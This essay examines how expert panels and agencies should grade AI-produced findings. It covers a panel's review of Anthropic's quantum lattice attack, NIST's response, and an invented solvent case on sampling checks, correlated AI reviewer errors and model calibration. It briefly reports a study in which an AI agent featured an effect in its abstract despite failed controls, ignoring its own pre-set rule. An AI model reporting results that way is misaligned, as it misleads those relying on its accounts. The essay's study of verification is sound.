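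| Asserted by the panel | Against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. |
| Treated as evidence | The results on unstructured lattices are "meaningful evidence" that mainstream systems of that kind can resist quantum computers. |
| Predicted | Researchers will probably improve the attack in the near future. |
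| Left open | Improvements may or may not make the standards cheaper to break. |
| Recommended | Users should continue the move to post-quantum systems, choose the highest security level they can support, and make systems easy to replace. Standards bodies should approve more varied designs. AI companies should share what they find. |

The statement becomes less clear about the distinction between the first two rows as it goes on. The panel first calls the attack Anthropic's "claim", but three paragraphs later it explains where "this asymptotic improvement" comes from, as if the attack were established. Its members may well be satisfied that the attack is sound, but they never say so.

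Cryptographers had a recent reason to be careful about this. In August, Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. By the 15th, three researchers had shown that the algorithm could not work, however the analysis was repaired (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). A panel that had adopted the claim would have had to retract it, which it could have avoided by writing "Simon claims". But readers can't tell from that wording how far the panel believes the claim. Adding a sentence such as "three of us have read the whole proof and found no error" or "none of us has yet checked the proof" would have helped.

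The panel is clearest about how much computation the attack would take. In a footnote, it reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards this way, under assumptions that favour the attacker. It used AI models to help make the attack more efficient and then estimate how many operations it would need. It does not say which models it used or whether anyone repeated their work by hand. If the models were Anthropic's, the company's technology helped both to produce the finding and to assess it.

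An arithmetic mistake would hardly matter, because even if the estimate were too high by a factor of a trillion trillion, the attack would still take about 2⁹²⁰ operations. The greater risk is that the models and the panel missed a much better version of the attack, which would make the published estimate falsely reassuring. The estimate also leaves out FN-DSA, a third lattice scheme that Ryan lists as potentially affected.

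The panel says almost nothing else about how it checked the papers. It does not say how many members read them, how long they spent, whether they reran the machine-checked proofs or whether anybody disagreed. An auditor's limited assurance report would have to summarise the work done. Having only two weeks is a fair reason for not finishing, but readers should know what remains to be checked.

The panel's prediction is cautious but vague. Any small gain in efficiency would count as an improvement, and "near future" could mean a month or five years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more specific about what to look for in a post quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). ML-KEM and ML-DSA combine several blocks of size 256 and use more blocks for higher security. The computation the attack needs rises very steeply with the number of blocks, and Aaronson thinks the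 attack's effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can slow that growth. The panel could have said that this development would change its assessment.

The panel's main recommendation is more solid than its account of the attack. The panel advises continuing the move to post-quantum systems because a quantum computer could break the existing ones with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. This advice holds even if Anthropic's claim turns out to be false, so the panel didn't need to finish checking the claim first. The strength of the other recommendations is harder to judge because the panel "encourages" one thing, "recommends" several and "strongly recommends" greater variety in standards, without explaining how these terms differ. In GRADE, a "strong" recommendation would mean that nearly all well-informed users should agree with it.

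### How much a failed search is worth

Anthropic reported that it found no better attack on other systems. Unlike a proof that an attack works, which is complete in itself, a failed search supports a system's security only to the extent that it would have been likely to find a weakness if one existed.

Likelihood ratios make this exact. The table shows how much more confident experts should become if they initially give a system a 90% chance of being sound and a search then finds no flaws.

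| Chance that the search would find a real weakness | Likelihood ratio for soundness | New probability that the system is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 90.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 94.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 98.9% |

An afternoon's search might belong in the top row, and a long, varied one in the middle or bottom row. Anthropic's sentence reads the same in each case, so the panel urges AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they put into each. Without this information, "meaningful evidence" could mean a change of half a percentage point or of nine.

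The searcher's ability matters as well as the effort. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an Anthropic model improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, in July 2026. The previous best attack dated from 2013. The new attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs an impractical amount of data, so the full cipher is not in danger. Still, the thirteen years without a better attack were less evidence of the weakened cipher's security than people might have thought.

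The same episode also makes the model's failed searches better evidence that a system is secure, because the model has found weaknesses that others missed. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes a second result from the model that month, an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. A company could measure this ability by testing its model on 20 systems it has never seen, each with a known weakness. If the model found 14 of the weaknesses, a failed search on a comparable system would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 in favor of there being no weakness. That ratio would be too high if unknown weaknesses are harder to find than the ones in the test, which seems likely.

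One company's failure to find a better attack is also limited evidence about what another will find, because ten failed searches by one model may share a blind spot that a different model doesn't have. In a footnote, the panel mentions recent conventional attacks on structured lattices that use a result from OpenAI and are slightly faster than older attacks for very large sizes. Anthropic reported no conventional improvement on mainstream lattice systems.

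Companies have good reason to hesitate over full disclosure. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. But the two companies had also found other weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and they were withholding their methods and exact discovery timelines. Even a list of failed attacks can reveal sensitive information. If a company tests ten systems and publishes the nine that resisted attack, others will start work on the tenth. The company could instead give the details to a panel in confidence, and the panel could publish how much weight it gives them.

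### "Remains confident" and "less confident"

In its response of 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It then told organisations to speed up their move to those standards, starting with high-risk systems.

NIST's endorsement is firmer than the panel's and explains less. The panel limits its main assertion to the present, to two named standards and to one attack, and expects the attack to improve. NIST covers all its post-quantum standards in one sentence, with no time limit and no account of how it assessed the research. Ryan had expected NIST and other experts to need weeks or months to work out what the findings meant for the standards. NIST had at most 17 days, if it was among the government bodies that received the drafts on 16 November. It also wrote the standards,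 so it was assessing its own work. The verdict could still be right, and the panel's cost estimate supports it, but readers have to take NIST's assessment on trust.

Anthropic described a change in its confidence rather than a level of confidence. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company became somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run, while still counting them among the strongest available. In a passage that Tsai quotes, Reuters instead reported a loss of confidence in the standards themselves. The difference matters because the lattices in the standards are much smaller than those on which the attack does well.

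"Remains confident" and "less confident" can both be true of the same expert, though they seem to conflict. If an expert's probability that ML-KEM will last 30 years falls from 98% to 93%, the expert is still confident, but their doubt has more than tripled, from 2% to 7%. Stating the old and new probabilities would show both facts, whereas NIST's wording obscures the increase in doubt and a headline about falling confidence obscures how confident the expert still is.

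NIST was also unclear about which findings it meant. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported that US agencies had announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat". These discoveries were separate from the lattice papers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work, not the private disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed this in the joint statement of 5 December, writing that the other weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but outsiders cannot examine the findings behind the companies' assurance.

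### What survived in the news

Otto kept most of the panel's distinctions, reporting that the attack is slower than known methods against the systems in use, that the panel expects improvements, and that nobody knows whether these will lead to a practical attack. But Otto left out the AI models' part in estimating the computation required, and wrote that breaking today's encryption would take a 302-digit number of operations. The panel's figure, 2¹⁰⁰⁰, does have 302 digits, but it applies only to this attack. Older attacks need far less computation, so a reader could think the standards are much stronger than anyone has claimed.

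Headlines left out more. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption*, has only the word "theoretical" to convey that the attack needs a quantum computer and beats older attacks only at sizes nobody uses. Gizmodo instead played the finding down. The headline of Pearl (2026), *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be 'Nothingburger' in a Good Way*, omits the panel's prediction, and the summary explains that the necessary computers don't exist yet. That suggests the attack will work once engineers build them, but no computer could perform 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

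The short headline of Page (2026), *No, Anthropic didn't break encryption. Here's why cryptographers are still worried*, keeps both halves of the panel's message. The distinction between what Anthropic claimed and what the panel adopted is harder to fit into a headline, and the panel itself had not drawn it very clearly.

### Two sentences rewritten

The illustration below shows how different two of the panel's sentences would look with an explicit probability and basis. The probabilities and the details of the checking are invented, and the panel endorsed none of them.

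The panel wrote that it is "reasonable to expect" improvements to the attack in the near future. It could have written:

> We think there is a 90% chance that by the end of 2027 somebody will publish a version of this attack that needs at least a million times less computation against ML-KEM-512, and a 3% chance that a version published by then will beat the best older attacks on ML-KEM-512. Four of us studied the attack for two weeks and reduced the computation it needs with the help of AI models. We have not tried to prove a limit on how far it can be reduced.

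It also wrote that it views the results on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" of their security. For the failed search alone, it could have written:

> Before this report, we thought it 90% probable that mainstream unstructured-lattice systems have no weakness that a quantum computer could exploit in practice. We now think it 92% probable. We assumed that Anthropic's search had a 20% chance of finding such a weakness if there was one. We have not seen its records of the search.

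Readers of the first version can tell by the start of 2028 whether the panel's main prediction came true. They also get an answer to the question the panel left open, and a company can plan differently for a 3% risk than for a 30% one. The second version shows how little the failed search adds under these assumptions. An expert who thinks the search had a 50% chance of success can replace the 20% with that figure and get 95%.

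Giving numbers would have had drawbacks. The twenty-one cryptographers might have needed days to agree on them, during a weekend when, as Pearl recounts, people online feared that AI companies had found a way to defeat the encryption protecting web traffic. A journalist could have turned "3%" into a headline about the chance that encryption will fail. Two weeks of study also gives little basis for distinguishing 3% from 1% or 8%, so a range such as "1–10%" would have been better.

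The 20% in the second rewrite is even weaker, because the panel would have had almost nothing to base it on. Until AI companies report what they tried, the panel could publish the calculation for several possible values and say that it doesn't know which is right.

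## Grading an AI finding that can be only partly checked

The probabilities in the two rewritten sentences for the cryptographers' panel were invented. An issuing body can calculate such probabilities if it has kept records of earlier AI findings, as another invented case shows.

Factories use a certain solvent, and the law limits its concentration in workplace air to 10 milligrams per cubic metre. An AI system analyses animal experiments, workers' health records and air measurements in 200 steps, and concludes that the government should halve the limit to 5 milligrams. The safety agency's toxicologists have time to redo 40 of the steps, with some help from a different company's AI model. They choose the steps at random and find no mistakes.

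The agency first writes down the factual claim behind "should halve", which is that years of work in air with 10 milligrams of the solvent per cubic metre damage the liver of more than one worker in 1,000, and years at 5 milligrams do not. The finding counts as right if a full review, in which experts redo everything, later supports this claim.

### What 40 correct steps show

If one of the 200 steps is wrong, the sample has an 80% chance (160/200) of missing it. If two are wrong, the chance of missing both is 64% (160/200 × 159/199). Each further wrong step multiplies the result by another fraction (158/198, then 157/197, and so on).

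| Wrong steps among the 200 | Chance that all 40 sampled steps are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 12 | 6.3% |
| 13 | 4.96% |

If 13 or more steps were wrong, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time, so 12 is the largest number of wrong steps compatible with the result at the 95% level. Concluding that there is a 95% chance of 12 or fewer wrong steps would repeat the prosecutor's fallacy.

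In the first section's example, a clean sample was reassuring about any single bridge. It is less reassuring about the solvent analysis because the steps depend on one another. If the AI system misread one dose by a factor of ten in step 31, the recommended limit could be wrong even though the other 199 steps are right, and the toxicologists had only a one in five chance of noticing. They would need to redo 190 of the 200 steps to have a 95% chance of catching a single wrong one. Redoing 80 would lower the largest compatible number of wrong steps from 12 to 5 but would still miss a lone error 60% of the time.

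The calculation also assumes that the toxicologists can redo any step they pick. Suppose 30 of the steps depend on judgements nobody at the agency knows how to test, such as which animal experiments best represent human exposure. If the toxicologists sampled 40 of the other 170 steps and found no mistakes, that result would be compatible with up to 10 mistakes among those 170 and any number among the 30.

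### Where the mistakes tend to be

Research on AI-written reports suggests that the steps hardest to check are also the most likely to be wrong. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing its reports. Scientists assessed 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers the system had relied on. They found that 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the results. These percentages imply about 19 interpretive statements, so the true accuracy rate for these statements could be from about 36% to 77%. Newer systems may do better.

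*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a more recent study, found a similar pattern. A reviewer re-ran the calculations in the first drafts of five AI-written papers and reproduced the reported numbers every time. The main faults were in interpretation, so redoing the calculations alone would not have caught them. In one draft, control runs with scrambled inputs produced effects as large as the real ones. The AI agent still presented the real effect in the abstract, without applying a rule it had written before it saw the results.

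A careless check can miss an error even in a plain number. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's files, but they came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A search for the number anywhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these. In the solvent case, the analysis might give 12 milligrams as the lowest dose that harmed rats when that figure comes from a table about mice. A toxicologist who starts from 12 and repeats the arithmetic will get the same answer as the AI system, so redoing a step has to include tracing its inputs to their source.

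The agency could learn more from checking 40 steps if it chose only some of them at random. It could first change the result of each step slightly and see how far the recommended limit moves. If 15 steps affect the limit much more than the rest, the toxicologists could redo all 15 and choose the other 25 at random, though they would learn less about the remaining steps from a smaller random sample. For a step that needs judgement, two toxicologists could each make their own choice before seeing the AI system's.

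### Starting from the track record

To turn the clean sample into a probability, the agency needs starting odds. Suppose the same AI system has produced 200 earlier findings on exposure limits, and full reviews found 180 of them (90%) right and the other 20 wrong. The agency ran its random 40-step check on each finding when it arrived. Of the 180 right findings, 171 (95%) passed, as did 6 of the 20 wrong ones (30%).

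Those rates are plausible. A finding with five wrong steps would pass about a third of the time, as the table above shows, and a right finding can fail if the toxicologists happen to pick a step with a harmless mistake. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/30, or about 3.17, and the starting odds are 9 to 1:

9 × 3.17 = 28.5, or a probability of 96.6%.

Geneticists calibrate their prediction tools in much the same way, but they have thousands of variants with known answers. The agency has only 20 wrong findings, so the true share of wrong findings that pass could be from about 15 to 52%, which would put the final probability between 94 and 98%.

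The choice of comparable findings can matter more than the check. If the agency had counted only proposals to cut a limit by half or more, and only 75% of those had proved right, passing the same check would have raised confidence in the finding to 90.5%. Both choices may be defensible, so the agency should decide which earlier findings count before it sees the check's result.

### Second checks and shared errors

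The agency now asks for a review of the whole analysis by a third company's AI model, and the analysis passes. Suppose this review also passes 95% of correct findings and 30% of incorrect ones. The table follows 1,000 findings through both checks, with and without shared errors.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Pass the first check | 855 | 30 | 96.6% |
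| Also pass an independent second check | 812 | 9 | 98.9% |
| Also pass a second check that misses 80% of the errors the first one missed | 812 | 24 | 97.1% |

An independent review would remove 21 of the 30 wrong findings that got through the first check. The overlapping review removes only six.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so waiting for better models won't solve the problem.

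*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that newer models' errors overlap strongly. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two answers. But all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. By one statistical measure, the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that no panel of current models could be worth more than about 2.6.

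These studies suggest that an 80% overlap, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 between the two checks' errors, is pessimistic but plausible. The errors of the three models that Hossain and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same items. If the errors of the agency's two checks were equally correlated, the second would pass 0.30 + 0.56 × 0.70, or 69%, of the wrong findings that the first had passed, and the final probability would be 97.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Nobody has measured the figure for toxicology reviews, and the agency has only six suitable cases of its own, so 80% remains an assumption.

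A majority vote doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes how such errors arise. In one chemistry problem, all four models on a panel gave the energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. In the solvent case, every model might convert rat doses to human doses by the same textbook rule, even if human livers break this solvent down unusually slowly.

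*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows mathematically that repeating similar checks has diminishing value. The errors that survive several checks are those the checker is least able to catch. If a fifth of wrong findings contain an error that no check of this kind can catch, no number of passes could raise the agency's probability that the finding is right above 97.8%, even if the checks never rejected a right finding. Once only uncatchable errors are left, each further pass slightly lowers that probability, because wrong findings always pass while right ones still fail 5% of the time.

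A different kind of check is worth more than another similar one. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even though it didn't know whose answers it was checking.

Using another company's model for the second review may help catch errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's skill rather than from using two different models.

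The agency would probably learn more from new evidence. It could test the blood of 300 exposed workers for signs of liver damage, and mistakes that language models share would not affect the result.

### The AI system's own confidence

The AI system also assigns the solvent finding a probability of 99%. The agency should not copy this figure into its statement, because models' stated confidence can be too high or too low.

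Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, its forecast chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A forecast of success is different from confidence in a finished answer, so this result may exaggerate how overconfident the model would be about a completed analysis.

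Other models state too little confidence, at least on some tasks. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports how well models identified the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 17.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, was right 5% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 43%.

Calibration can also vary within one model's answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that, in a test where the evidence was easy to find, Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when it stated a confidence of 90% or more, and was right about 95% of the time. When it stated 80–89%, it was right only 65% of the time, though there were just 20 such answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so its confidence did little to separate good answers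 from bad ones.

The agency can treat "99%" as a score and look up how often earlier findings with similar scores proved right. If the system stated at least 95% for all 200 earlier findings, its "99%" corresponds to a success rate of about 90%, which the agency has already used as its starting point. If instead the system stated at least 95% for only 120 of them, and 115 of those proved right compared with 65 of the other 80, the agency could start from 96% for the solvent.

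### Experts who have studied the system

A toxicologist who has seen many of the system's mistakes may be able to guess when it is about to make another. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested this idea on a program that sorted electricity grid disturbances into generator failures and other events. The program was right 85% of the time.

In *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores*, Fallon, Yin and Anderson (2022) gave one power-systems expert 62 past events to study, with the program's mistakes marked. The expert then estimated how likely the program was to be right about each of 62 other events. Many of the estimates came from simple counts. For example, the expert gave an event with a large spike in the data 0.6 because the program had been right about three of the five similar events in the first set.

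The program's own confidence score predicted its mistakes, but the expert's estimates alone did not. The average of the two was slightly more strongly associated with the program's accuracy than the program's score alone. Averaging in a novice's estimates did not strengthen the association. This evidence is weak because it comes from one expert and 62 events, and a somewhat smaller p-value does not prove that one score predicts better than another.

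Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's press release, *Want Better AI?* (2023), said that humans had predicted the system's performance more accurately and that the accuracy of the confidence score had doubled in some analyses. The 2022 report does not support those claims, though the release may draw on later work.

Fallon and colleagues planned to improve the training by testing experts repeatedly, with feedback, until they reached a minimum standard. The agency could do the same with its 200 earlier findings by showing its toxicologists half of them, including ten of the wrong ones, and seeing whether they can pick out the wrong ones in the other half. Unless they can, their hunches about the solvent should not change the probability, though the agency could still mention any specific worry they have.

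### The agency's statement

Any of the 160 unchecked steps could overturn the conclusion, so the agency disclaims an opinion on the analysis, as an auditor would, but adds a probability based mainly on the AI system's track record. The statement could read:

> We think there is about a 97% probability that years of work in air with 10 milligrams of the solvent per cubic metre damage the liver of more than one worker in 1,000, and that years at 5 milligrams do not. Other reasonable assumptions give figures from 92 to 99%. The AI system that produced this finding has made 200 earlier findings on exposure limits, and 180 proved right. Our toxicologists, with help from another company's AI model, redid 40 randomly chosen steps out of 200 and found no mistakes. In the past, 95% of right findings and 30% of wrong ones have passed this check. A third company's AI model reviewed the whole analysis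 and raised no objection. We assumed that this review would miss 80% of the errors that our check missed. We did not redo the other 160 steps or examine the original health records, and a single error could change the conclusion. We express no opinion on whether the analysis is sound. The government may set a temporary limit of 5 milligrams for two years, and employers may use this figure when they design new ventilation. Nobody should use this statement to decide a compensation claim or to set a limit for another solvent. We will withdraw it if anyone finds an error that moves the recommended limit above 7 milligrams, or if next year's blood tests show no more liver damage in exposed workers than in others. The statement lapses on 31 December 2028 unless we renew it.

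The range of 92 to 99% comes from varying two inputs together. With only 200 earlier findings, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 85 to 93%, and the share of wrong findings that pass the first check could be from 15 to 52%. A reader who thinks that only 75% of such findings are right can use that figure instead, and would arrive at 92% after both checks.

The decision to set a temporary limit is the same at any probability in this range. Suppose a lower limit would cost employers £30 million over two years and, if the claim is right, would prevent £60 million worth of illness. The lower limit is then worthwhile if the claim is more than 50% likely to be right. Further checking would delay the temporary limit without changing the decision. A permanent limit costs more and is harder to reverse, so it makes sense to wait for the blood tests before setting one.

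"Not checked" should not suggest that the agency suspects those steps. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict automatic checker that confirmed only about a quarter of the numbers they examined. People then traced more than half of the numbers it could not confirm to a proper source. If the agency had rejected every finding with unconfirmed steps, it would have rejected all 180 of the system's correct findings along with the 20 wrong ones.

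### Testing the grades

The agency should also check whether its probabilities are accurate. To tell whether the claims it grades at 95% prove true 95% of the time rather than 90%, it needs about 180 resolved findings, meaning findings that a full review has shown to be true or false.

Among 180 claims, an agency that is right 95% of the time should expect 9 to be false, and an agency that is right 90% of the time should expect 18. The agency can decide in advance that it will accept its grades as accurate if no more than 11 prove false. If its true accuracy is 90%, it has a chance of just under 5% of passing this test by luck. If its true accuracy is 95%, it has a chance of about 81% of passing. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The standard approximation gives nearly the same number of findings:

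n = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05)² ≈ 183.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%, and the final 0.05 is the gap between the two accuracies. Larger gaps are much easier to detect. About 23 resolved findings are enough to tell 75% accuracy from 95%, so the agency would soon notice if its grades were badly wrong.

An agency that uses many different probabilities can measure their overall accuracy with a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Taken literally, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about the mathematical problems scored 0.351, which is worse than always saying 50%. The Brier score uses every statement the agency has issued,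 but it doesn't show which grades are inaccurate.

### When answers come slowly

An agency that grades 20 findings a year at 95% would need nine years to issue 180 of them, and the full reviews could take several more. It has a few ways to learn sooner:

- It can choose ten findings at random each year and pay for full reviews of them.
- It can attach short-term predictions to its statements. For the solvent, it might give an 85% chance that next year's blood tests will show more liver damage in exposed workers. This tests the agency's judgement within a year, though not its grade for the main claim.
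- It can test its checks on old analyses with known errors, which takes weeks. Han warns that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones that a particular AI system tends to make. The system's own past mistakes are therefore better test material than planted ones.

The agency should choose findings for full review at random because the findings that others choose to review are not typical. Suppose that 90 of 100 findings are right. Manufacturers challenge the ones that look weak, so within three years full reviews have settled 8 of the 10 wrong findings but only 32 of the 90 right ones. The agency's record would then show an accuracy of 80% (32 out of 40) instead of the true 90%. The record could also overstate accuracy if nobody looks again at a finding once the law has changed.

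### When the developer replaces the model

AI companies replace their models often, and a track record applies only to the model whose findings were checked. The solvent finding keeps its grade when a new model comes out, because neither the analysis nor the evidence for it has changed. But the agency can't assume that 90% of the new model's findings will be right.

A new model is usually more capable, but its stated confidence may be less reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 15 models. The two best models did about as well as a human tester, while five did worse than someone who guessed at random and said so. The worst was one of Google's most recent models at the time.

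The agency could keep the old record but give it less weight. For example, it could count the 200 earlier findings as if they were 20, of which 18 were right. If the new model's first ten resolved findings are all right, the estimate becomes 28 out of 30, or 93%. If only six are right, it becomes 24 out of 30, or 80%. With the old record at full weight, four wrong findings out of ten would have lowered the estimate only to 89%, and the agency would have been slow to notice that the new model was worse. The choice of 20 is a judgement, so the agency should publish it.

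The agency would also have to measure again how well its check works, because Han cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. Suppose that 95% of the new model's findings are right, but 60% of its wrong findings pass the 40-step check instead of 30%. A pass then raises the probability from 95% to 96.8%, hardly better than the 96.6% the agency reached with the old model.
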